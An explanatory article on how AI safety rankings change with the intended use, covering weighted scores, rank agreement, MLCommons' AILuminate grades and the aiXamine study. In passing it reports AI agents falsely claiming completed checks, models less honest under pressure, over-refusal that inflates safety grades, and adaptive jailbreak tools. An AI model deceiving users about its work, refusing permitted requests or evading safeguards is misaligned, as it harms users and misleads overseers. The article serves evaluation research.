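# Use-specific and universal safety rankings of AI models

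## What a safety ranking is and how the intended use can change it

A safety ranking orders AI models by their behavior on tests for harmful, careless or dishonest conduct. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. An evaluator, such as a university group, industry body or company, gives every model the same questions and tasks, scores the responses and publishes the results. Researchers call a set of test items and its scoring rule a benchmark.

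A universal safety ranking puts AI models in one order for everybody, while a use-specific ranking may put them in a different order for a hospital than for a software company. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that older branches of engineering rarely face this choice, because engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models mostly concerns "upstream" safety, meaning behaviour that matters whatever the application, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

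In *AI safety is not a model property*, published by Normal Tech in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningful only in a specified context. For example, a model that helps with an essay has no way to detect whether the essay is somebody's homework. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they apply it less firmly to bias and accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this argument but holds that some safety measures belong in the model itself.

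### Three deployers and three failures

A deployer is the organisation that builds a model into a product or service and is responsible for its use. Examples include a clinic whose assistant reads patient records and drafts replies, a platform whose customers let AI agents work in their mail, files and code, and a company whose app chats with children and helps with their schoolwork.

All three can suffer privacy failures, deception, and harmful compliance. In a privacy failure, the model gives information about a person to someone who should not have it. In deception, the model states or implies something that its own evidence or record contradicts, which is different from plain factual error, usually called hallucination. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a request that it should have refused. The opposite error, refusing a request that deserved an answer, is called over-refusal.

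A privacy failure is probably the most serious risk for the clinic. Nobody can take back a disclosed diagnosis, and patients who lose trust may withhold information their doctors need. Deception is nearly as serious. If the assistant falsely claims to have checked a prescription against a patient's allergies, the patient may be harmed before anyone notices. Harmful compliance matters too, but over-refusal also does harm, because many of the clinic's users are staff who have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons.

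Customers of the agent platform read the agent's report instead of watching each step. If the agent falsely reports that the tests passed or the refund went out, the error carries over into everything based on the report. A privacy failure could send a customer's passwords to a stranger, and harmful compliance could lead to fraud from a customer's own account. Both are grave, but the customer at least has a chance of finding out if the agent logs its actions honestly.

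Children are less able than adults to judge an answer, so harmful compliance is the main danger for the app, most obviously when the model gives instructions for self-harm. Other dangers are that the model leaks a name or school address, or pretends to be a human friend.

These priorities are assumptions about typical products, and nobody has measured the losses. The general point that harm depends on context has wide support. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another. They gave the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

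### Scores, weights and floors

A criterion is one kind of behaviour that an evaluator scores separately, such as privacy or honesty. A model's scores on all criteria, side by side and uncombined, make up its profile. A grade is a single label or number that combines several criteria. The simplest way to get from a profile to a grade is a weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight in the total. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.

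The table shows four invented models with invented scores out of 100. The last three columns give the weighted sums for the three deployers, with the weights for privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests in brackets.

| Model | Privacy | Honesty | Refusal of harmful requests | Medical (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Agent (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Children's (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 82 | 76 | 80 |
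| B | 70 | 90 | 80 | 78 | 84 | 80 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 95 | 79 | 79 | 87 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 75 | 64.5 | 66 | 70 |

Model A's medical score, for example, is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 45 + 21 + 16 = 82. The clinic should choose model A, the agent platform should choose B, and the children's app should choose C, although all three deployers see the same underlying scores. A rank reversal occurs when two models change order because the weights, tests or conditions change.

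Deployers can sometimes compare two models without knowing the exact weights. A and B have the same refusal score, so A's total minus B's is 20 × (privacy weight − honesty weight). A therefore beats B for any deployer who gives privacy more weight than honesty, and they tie for the children's app, which weights privacy and honesty equally.

Model D comes last for every deployer because A, B and C each dominate it. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. No choice of weights can put D above any of the other three, because every term in the difference between the totals is zero or favours the better model. If one model in every pair dominates the other, a single universal ranking serves all deployers. Deployers can rank two models in opposite orders only if each scores better than the other on at least one criterion.

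A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Model A leads for the clinic despite an honesty score of 70, because its privacy score more than compensates. A deployer who finds that unacceptable can set a floor, or minimum score, on one criterion and exclude any model below it. An honesty floor of 75 excludes A and D, which leaves C as the clinic's best choice, with a weighted score of 79 to B's 78.

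The arithmetic treats a point on one criterion as equal to a point on another, but real tests seldom have comparable scales. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.0 points on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but only 6.6 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. With equal weights, sycophancy could separate the models' total scores by nearly six times as much as bias could. A deployer who gives a large weight to a criterion on which all models score about the same will hardly change the ranking.

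### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the difference between the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings and the number that are in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

Models A, B and C form three pairs. The clinic's order is A, C, B. A second clinic with weights of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 would get C, A, B. The two clinics' orders differ on A and C and match on the other two pairs, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The agent platform's order is B, C, A, the reverse of the first clinic's, so those two orders differ on all three pairs and tau is −1.

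Adding model D raises tau from −1 to 0, because the clinic and the platform agree on the three pairs that involve D, out of six in total. They still rank the three serious candidates in opposite orders. Including many weak models can therefore make two rankings look more alike than they are for someone choosing among the strongest. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.5 means that the two rankings disagree on a quarter of the pairs.

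### Three ways in which a use changes the order

The simplest way for the intended use to change a ranking is to change the weights on the same scores, as in the invented table. Weights can also change which model ranks first in real tables, since Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, found no model that was best on all nine of their scores. An evaluator can solve this problem by publishing all the scores, so that each deployer can recalculate the ranking with its own weights, though choosing sensible weights is harder.

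A use can also call for different tests of the same criterion. Deniz and colleagues' privacy score combines four tests. Two check whether a model reproduces email addresses or personal details from texts it may have memorised. A third checks whether it refuses to disclose items such as bank details, and the fourth compares its judgements about privacy with human ones. A clinic worried about one patient's record appearing in another patient's conversation would want a test for that specific problem.

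Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) show in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* how much the choice of test can matter. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared the model rankings. Rankings from safety benchmarks for the same concept were often weakly correlated. The ranking on BBQ was closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Desai and her co-authors acknowledge that weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad, because two benchmarks may capture different and equally valid parts of a broad idea like bias. Either way, a deployer cannot tell from a label such as "bias" which part was tested.

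Honesty is a good example. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from factual accuracy. Highly capable models tended to get over 70% of facts right, but no model was explicitly honest under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. The models are now old, but an agent platform that mistook an accuracy score for an honesty score could still choose the wrong model.

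Even the format of the questions can change which model ranks higher. Gringras gave five models 70 sycophancy questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 42.1% of the time. With open questions, Opus 4.6 resisted more often, at 75.0% compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open ones, so part of the change may come from the scoring.

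Some tests have to take account of who the users are. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from three models and had a fourth model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The judge rated the advice 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but rated the same advice 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. The researchers did not check these ratings against a large set of human ones. The drop appeared in all three models, so it is better evidence for where to set a minimum safety score than for which model to rank first. Reweighting the scores in a published profile cannot show how a model would do on a test that takes the user into account.

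Finally, the intended use can change a safety ranking because the same model may be configured differently for it. A configuration is the model together with the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), filters and tools it is deployed with. These choices affect behaviour so strongly that, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), nobody can assess safety properties apart from the surrounding system.

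Gringras tested this by asking the same questions directly and then through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. In one scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results. The table gives the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce |
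|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Opus 4.6 falls from first place to third. Three of the ten pairs change order, which gives a tau of 0.4. With about 500 questions per cell, the small gaps among the lower four under map-reduce could easily be chance, but GPT-5.2's new lead over Opus 4.6 is too wide to be chance.

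The other two scaffolds had much smaller effects, each lowering the safety rate by only 0.8 points across all models and benchmarks. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. These percentages are weak evidence about rankings, because the order of models changes only when a scaffold affects them differently, as map-reduce did on sycophancy. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and asks for an independent replication. If the finding holds, a deployer with an unusual configuration has to test that configuration, because a safety profile of the bare model describes a different system.

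### Ways to publish the results

An evaluator who publishes one grade has to choose the weights for everyone. In the invented example, equal weights put C first with 81.7, ahead of A and B at 80. The children's app loses nothing by choosing C, but the clinic loses 3 points on its own scale and the agent platform loses 5. Whether such losses matter depends on what a point stands for, so a rank reversal alone is a weak argument against a single grade. The grade may also be unreliable. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks at 0.251, where 1 would be perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. An interval that wide gives little reason to approve or reject a model on one number, though it doesn't show that a composite is worthless.

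With several use-specific grades, the evaluator could choose weights, tests and configurations for each kind of use. This is the only one of the four options that can deal with all three kinds of change, but it takes the most resources. Someone must also decide where one use ends and the next begins. A mental-health chatbot for teenagers, for example, belongs with both the clinic and the children's app.

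A profile with free weights lets deployers choose the weights themselves. This suits deployers with the staff to think through their priorities, but a careless or self-interested deployer can choose weights that favour the model it already wanted.

The last option sets a common floor and lets each deployer rank the models that meet it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions give this some support, since they accept that some material, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is wrong however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. Deployers can still disagree about the models that meet the floor. If the honesty floor of 75 applied to all three deployers in the example, only B and C would remain, and the agent platform would still choose B while the clinic and the children's app chose C.

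## A single grade for general chat: MLCommons AILuminate

AILuminate is a public safety benchmark that gives a chatbot one overall grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons, an industry association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, released it in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that supports AI testing tools. MLCommons chose one set of criteria and weights for everyone. It also publishes a grade for each type of hazard, so a deployer can partly see how a chatbot's safety varies by hazard.

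### How a system gets its grade

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the method for version 1.0. The test covers twelve categories of hazard in three groups.

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas or nuclear bombs |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; defamation; hate; intellectual property; privacy |
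| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections |

A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. A chatbot may give information about suicide, for example, but may not encourage or enable it. It may repeat public information about a person but not a home address or bank account number. Health advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a professional, and raters must ignore whether the advice is true.

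The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some prompts come from a "naive" user, who asks for something harmful outright. Others come from a "knowledgeable" user, who adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Neither represents an expert attacker. Developers can use a separate practice set of the same size to look for problems in advance.

A group of language models then classifies each response as violating or not. To train these models, MLCommons had three people label each sample response and took the majority vote. It tuned the group to miss as few violations as possible, which means that many acceptable responses are wrongly flagged. MLCommons keeps the models and the rule for combining their classifications secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

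A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard, so lower is better:

S = (violating responses / all responses) × 100%

Because every category has 1,000 prompts, each has a weight of 1/12 in the overall score. MLCommons then divides the score by that of a reference system:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

The reference comes from the two best-scoring models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. MLCommons takes the worse of their scores, both overall and for each hazard. The ratio determines every grade except Excellent.

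| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* is 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but less than 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

Because the scale is relative, the standard rises as small open models become safer. A system graded Good today could get Fair under a later version of the benchmark, even if the system hasn't changed.

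The hazard grades follow the same rule, but each hazard has its own reference score. In one detailed MLCommons report, the boundaries for privacy are 51.3%, 25.7% and 8.6%, which implies that the reference violated the standard on about 17% of privacy prompts. A system could fail a quarter of them and still get Good. For suicide and self-harm, the boundaries are 44.7%, 22.4% and 7.5%. A system that failed 8% of the prompts in each category would get Very Good for privacy but only Good for self-harm. These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts are deliberate provocations and false alarms raise the figures.

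### Two systems with the same grade

Suppose the reference fails 20% of the prompts in every category, which is close to the rates those boundaries imply. Two hypothetical systems, X and Y, each fail 8% of the prompts in eleven categories and 68% in the remaining one.

| Category | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 68% (Poor) | 8% (Very Good) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8% (Very Good) | 68% (Poor) |
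| Each of the other ten | 8% (Very Good) | 8% (Very Good) |
| Overall | 13% (Good) | 13% (Good) |

Each system has 680 violations in its bad category and 80 in each of the others, for a total of 1,560 out of 12,000, or 13%. The ratio is 13 / 20 = 0.65, which is well within Good. Both systems get the same overall grade, even though a clinic should be wary of X and a children's app should be wary of Y.

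In an even worse case, a system could fail every privacy prompt and no others. It would have 1,000 violations, or 8.3%, and a ratio of 0.42, but its overall grade would still be Very Good.

### The published results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English results for version 1.0. It covers 15 systems, all from 2024, so it is little help in choosing among current models.

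| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with output moderation, Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

Twelve of the 15 systems are graded Good or better, and eight share the same grade, so the grade is more useful for setting a minimum standard than for ranking systems. A buyer could use it to rule out OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons included as a control, but not to choose between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even a one-grade difference may mean little. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error around a result can span several grades.

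MLCommons grades the two Mistral models with and without a filter that checks their output, and each rises from Fair to Good with the filter. MLCommons treats any change to the system prompt, settings or filters as a new system, so the published grade does not apply to a product with its own system prompt. This fits Gringras's finding that a scaffold can change which model looks safer.

MLCommons's French results cover only three systems. In English, Gemma 2 9B is Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation is Good, but in French the grades are reversed. This could be measurement error, but a company that serves French customers would still be unwise to rely on the English order. The French page names three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the conditions for inclusion but are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.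 Letting providers withhold grades makes public grading less useful to buyers.

In June 2026 MLCommons still listed its safety test as version 1.0, with overall and per-hazard grades for all the English and French systems. It had also released a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but did not name the models in its report on that test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models got Good or Very Good on AILuminate in standard use, but jailbreak attempts made every tested model less safe.

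### A grade designed for one use

MLCommons originally tied each of its safety benchmarks to a particular use case rather than presenting its work as a universal test. *AI Safety Benchmarks*, its page about the earlier trial version 0.5, defines a use case by the application, the kinds of user, the language and the region. The first benchmark was for general-purpose, low-risk chat in English, with a typical adult user in North America or Western Europe. MLCommons planned to add others.

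Version 1.0 is still for general-purpose chat. It treats all regions alike, although an international team wrote its prompts and guidelines in American English and followed US cultural norms. Ghosh and colleagues say that readers should interpret results strictly within the hazards and use cases tested. They also accept that some hazards depend on the application. Sexual content may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in an app for children, and their standard lets implementers drop that category where it doesn't apply. To get a grade on the official test, however, every system must go through all twelve categories.

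Each test consists of one prompt and one response. This leaves out harm that builds up over a long conversation or through repeated use, and MLCommons excludes bias for the same reason. The gaps affect the three deployers differently:

- For the clinic, the test can't reveal leaks between patients, because it doesn't give the model any records to protect. A wrong dose also passes if it comes with a disclaimer.
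- For the agent platform, the test involves no tools and no reports on completed work. Honesty, the platform's main concern, is not one of the twelve categories.
- For the children's app, the self-harm and sexual content categories are relevant, but a single exchange can't show whether a child comes to treat the chatbot as a human friend over several weeks.

Testing with single prompts also misses attackers who learn from each refusal. PRISM Eval, a company that worked with MLCommons, built a tool that keeps adjusting its prompts, and in preliminary tests their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Methods that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so a ranking of systems by their resistance to attack may depend on which methods the evaluator tries.

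### Can non-experts use it?

MLCommons wanted a single grade because many people face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system or allow its use. A word like "Good" is much easier to understand than twelve percentages, and some evidence from other fields suggests that lay readers use simple ratings better.

However, the word "Good" can also mislead. MLCommons' FAQ describes it as a "competitive" level of safety in one place and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. Buyers could reach different decisions depending on whether they read it as praise or as a bare pass.

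An average can also hide a failure that matters to the reader. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models in ten areas of safety. The average share of safe responses ranged from 52.4% for Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Yet Haiku scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, while Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation. The gap between Haiku's average and its privacy score was larger than the gap between the best and worst models' averages.

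Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the testing tool. The samples were also small. After he removed ambiguous prompts, 22 were left for privacy and impersonation, so Haiku's 45.5% means ten safe responses. No difference between any two models' averages was statistically significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The differences between areas were much clearer. Across all models, an average of 95.7% of responses were safe for misinformation, compared with 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Part of that gap depends on definitions, since the test counts imitating a public figure as a violation even where a developer might consider it satire.

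Larger and newer models show the same problem to a lesser degree. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported results from HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark with four risk categories. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90. GPT-5 was far ahead on system and operational risks (0.98 to 0.81) but behind on content safety (0.83 to 0.88). If content safety counted for 70% of the score for a children's app and the other categories for 10% each, Claude would lead 0.889 to 0.869.

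Publishing hazard grades beside the overall grade solves part of the problem, but only for people who read them. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let a company advertise its overall grade without mentioning the others, provided it gives details such as the version and language. MLCommons could instead cap the overall grade, for example by giving no more than Fair to a system with a Poor in any category. In the invented example, this would warn buyers about both X and Y while keeping the single grade. The minimum for each category would need to be set carefully, though. If Contreras had required 50% in every area, all 20 models would have failed, because none scored above 45.5% on privacy and impersonation.

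### Buyers without their own evaluators

Many companies that use AI have nobody who can test it. When AILuminate came out, MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, said that companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. A small company cannot compare the results if every developer reports different tests.

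This is a strong reason to want a common test, but it doesn't follow that the test should produce a single number. A small company can look up a privacy grade as easily as an overall grade if somebody tells it that privacy is what matters for its product. It will have more trouble working out how a score translates into harm, and neither kind of grade helps much with that.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels used. They argue that risk depends on both the likelihood and severity of a harm, as in other branches of safety engineering. AILuminate also counts passes and failures, so a response that encourages suicide adds one violation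 to the total, the same as financial advice without a disclaimer.

Yu and colleagues also calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can pose risks that differ tenfold once deployed, because harmful requests are more common in some settings than in others. Suppose two products use a model that fails on 10% of harmful requests. If one product gets 100 such requests in every 100,000 conversations and the other gets 10, the first will have ten failures and the second will have one. The model's grade would therefore be a poor guide to the expected harm in either product. Per-hazard grades would have the same weakness unless the deployer also knew how often each kind of request came up.

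### One target for developers

A well-known grade gives developers a reason to improve and makes their progress visible. To encourage improvement, MLCommons set the threshold for Excellent above what any tested system could reach. Twelve separate scores would probably put less pressure on developers, since nearly every company could find a good one to advertise.

Developers may train their models to pass the test instead of making them safer. Yu and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. To guard against this, MLCommons hides the official prompts and the evaluator, keeps spare prompts in reserve, and forbids developers to tune a system to refuse the topics in its hazard categories. It can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules. These measures make it harder to memorise the answers, but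 developers still know which twelve categories count and can neglect other hazards. This could do real damage if, as the *AI Index Report 2026* says, training that improves one aspect of responsible AI tends to make others worse.

The easiest way to improve the score is to refuse more requests. AILuminate does not measure usefulness, and MLCommons admits that a system could score well without giving any useful answers, though it considers such a system an outlier. A more cautious model can still get a better grade by refusing requests it should answer, which could make it a worse choice for the clinic.

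*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a newer single score, the Safety Index, that addresses this problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines five evaluations into the index and tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. Refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one both raise the score, with more weight on refusal, so a model that refuses everything no longer gets the top score.

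### Who chooses the weights?

A fixed grade rules out self-serving weights and stops a vendor from leaving out categories where it does badly. MLCommons doesn't allow partial official tests. A company may combine results from several AILuminate tests if it explains the method, but it can't present the combined figure as official. This protection matters most when the deployer's customers, rather than the deployer, would suffer from a bad choice.

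But MLCommons' weights are also a value judgement. It gives each category 1,000 prompts, so child sexual exploitation counts as much as intellectual property, though few people would call them equally serious. MLCommons made its design decisions by consensus in a working group open to anyone, but most participants were researchers and engineers, many from companies that develop AI, and there was no public comment period. Its weights are at least public and the same for every system, so critics can object to them more easily than to weights that each deployer chooses in private.

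Artificial Analysis reduces the disagreement by limiting the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index leaves out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Most deployers could probably accept one grade for what remains, but the clinic would still need another source for the criterion it cares about most.

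## One table of scores ranked for six deployments: the aiXamine study

AILuminate gives all twelve of its hazard categories the same weight, whatever a buyer wants the chatbot for. In August 2026, Deniz and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) reported tests of 121 language models on their platform, aiXamine. They ranked the 15 best models six times from the same scores, once with equal weights and five times with weights set for different kinds of deployment. Any difference in order between the rankings therefore comes only from the weights.

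### The nine criteria

aiXamine runs 46 tests, most of them existing public benchmarks, and sorts them into nine criteria. Fixed rules or other AI models score the answers. A model's score on a criterion is the plain average of its test scores, and its overall score is the plain average of the nine criteria. All the tests are in English. The researchers left the providers' content filters on, so the results for closed models describe the service that a customer would get.

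| Criterion | What a high score means | Range among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Right answers despite misleading changes to the wording | 61.6 to 77.2 |
| Code security | Code without known weaknesses | 68.0 to 80.1 |
| Fairness and bias | Little stereotyping or favouritism | 58.9 to 79.0 |
| Hallucination | Few factual errors or contradictions | 58.4 to 83.9 |
| Jailbreak robustness | Resistance to prompts that try to get around safeguards | 47.4 to 99.5 |
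| Privacy | Little disclosure of personal information | 48.4 to 91.1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Steady answers when the writing style is unusual | 82.4 to 91.6 |
| Over-refusal | Few refusals of harmless requests | 67.2 to 94.4 |
| Safety alignment | Few harmful responses to harmful requests | 85.2 to 99.3 |

Raising the weight on jailbreak robustness by ten percentage points can widen the gap between two leading models by about five points, but the same increase for unusual writing styles can add less than one point.

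### Four winners from one table

Each of the five use-specific profiles emphasises three things:

- Healthcare: hallucination, privacy and safety alignment.
- Code assistant: code security, adversarial robustness and jailbreak resistance.
- Customer chatbot: fairness, over-refusal and unusual writing styles.
- Content moderator: safety alignment, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal.
- Research: privacy, fairness and factual accuracy.

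The table gives the weighted scores of seven of the 15 models, with their ranks among all 15 in brackets.

| Profile | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Gemma4-31B | Claude-4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-27B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.8 (1) | 80.6 (2) | 80.0 (3) | 80.0 (4) | 78.0 (7) | 76.3 (9) | 76.0 (12) |
| Healthcare | 81.2 (2) | 79.4 (4) | 79.3 (5) | 81.6 (1) | 80.7 (3) | 72.3 (15) | 74.0 (12) |
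| Code assistant | 82.2 (1) | 78.3 (6) | 77.9 (7) | 79.8 (2) | 73.1 (14) | 78.6 (5) | 74.8 (11) |
| Customer chatbot | 82.1 (2) | 83.5 (1) | 82.1 (3) | 79.8 (6) | 80.1 (5) | 77.2 (11) | 77.4 (10) |
| Content moderator | 86.0 (1) | 83.2 (3) | 82.9 (5) | 85.4 (2) | 78.0 (12) | 82.6 (6) | 80.9 (10) |
| Research | 77.9 (3) | 78.2 (2) | 77.4 (4) | 77.2 (5) | 80.3 (1) | 69.1 (15) | 71.4 (11) |

Four models rank first in at least one of the six deployments, and eight of the 15 models move by more than five places between deployments. GPT-4o changes rank the most, from 1st for research to 14th for a code assistant. It has the best privacy score of any model but scores only 51.4 for jailbreak resistance.

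Neither GPT-5 nor Grok 4 moves by more than two places across the six deployments, and GPT-5 always ranks well above Grok 4. GPT-5 scores higher on six of the nine criteria and trails by at most 1.4 points on the other three, so it nearly dominates Grok 4. Grok 4 would rank above GPT-5 only if a deployer put about 87% or more of its weight on those three criteria, assuming it split the rest equally among the other six.

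Deniz and colleagues compared every pair of the six rankings and found a mean Kendall's tau of 0.455, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.57. On average, two profiles put about 29 of the 105 pairs of models (27%) in opposite orders. The tau values for individual pairs of profiles, calculated from the published ranks, vary widely.

| | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
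|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Healthcare | | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Code assistant | | | 0.22 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Customer chatbot | | | | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Content moderator | | | | | 0.14 |

The healthcare and research rankings nearly agree, as do the code assistant and content moderator rankings. The code assistant and research rankings are unrelated, disagreeing on 53 of the 105 pairs. If other studies found the same grouping, an evaluator might cover many uses with two or three grades.

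A change in ranking can still make very little difference to the score. If all five deployers chose GPT-5, the winner under equal weights, the loss on each use's own scale would be zero for the code assistant and content moderation, 0.4 points for healthcare, 1.4 for the customer chatbot and 2.4 for research. A software company that copied the research ranking and chose GPT-4o would lose 9.1 points. For these five uses, the equal-weight ranking is a much safer guide than a ranking made for a different use.

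The same holds for a hospital or company that wants to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Gemma4-31B is the best open-weight model for healthcare, customer chat and research. It scores 1.4 points below GPT-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, as a code assistant and 0.1 points below it as a content moderator.

### Random weights and a steadier ranking

The researchers also checked whether the six profiles they had picked were unusual. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely, and re-ranked all the models with each set. The mean tau between these rankings and the equal-weight ranking was 0.775, so about 11% of model pairs changed order on average. Either GPT-5, Gemini 3, Gemma4-31B or Claude-4.5 ranked first in 82% of the draws.

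This is the study's best evidence for a universal ranking. A buyer who didn't know its priorities could shortlist those four models and would usually have the right one among them. But the top of the table was less stable than the rest. Eight different models came first at least once, and on average a third of the equal-weight top five dropped out of the top five in a random draw.

The two values of tau, 0.455 and 0.775, measure different things. The higher figure covers all the models, including many weak ones that raise tau, as the invented model D did. It also compares each random ranking with the equal-weight ranking, which is a compromise between all the others. Among the top 15 models, the equal-weight ranking has a mean tau of 0.57 with the five use-specific rankings, while those five average only 0.40 with one another.

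### Why the leading models change places

Weights matter most when models that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on another. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures such tendencies. Across all the models, hallucination and code security scores rise together (r = 0.73), so it makes little difference which of the two a deployer weights more heavily. Privacy is nearly unrelated to most of the other criteria. Its average correlation with them, ignoring sign, is 0.13, and the only notable link is with safety alignment (r = 0.38). Models that resist jailbreaks better tend to have worse over-refusal scores (r = −0.39), because they also tend to refuse more harmless requests.

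A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take two criteria on which scores are equally spread out. One deployer gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation between the two deployers' total scores is the covariance of the totals divided by their variance:

ρ = (0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)

With r = 0.73, the totals have a correlation of 0.89, so the two deployers will rank most models alike. The correlation falls to 0.57 with r = 0.13 and to 0.10 with r = −0.39. At 0.10, one deployer's ranking is almost no help in predicting the other's.

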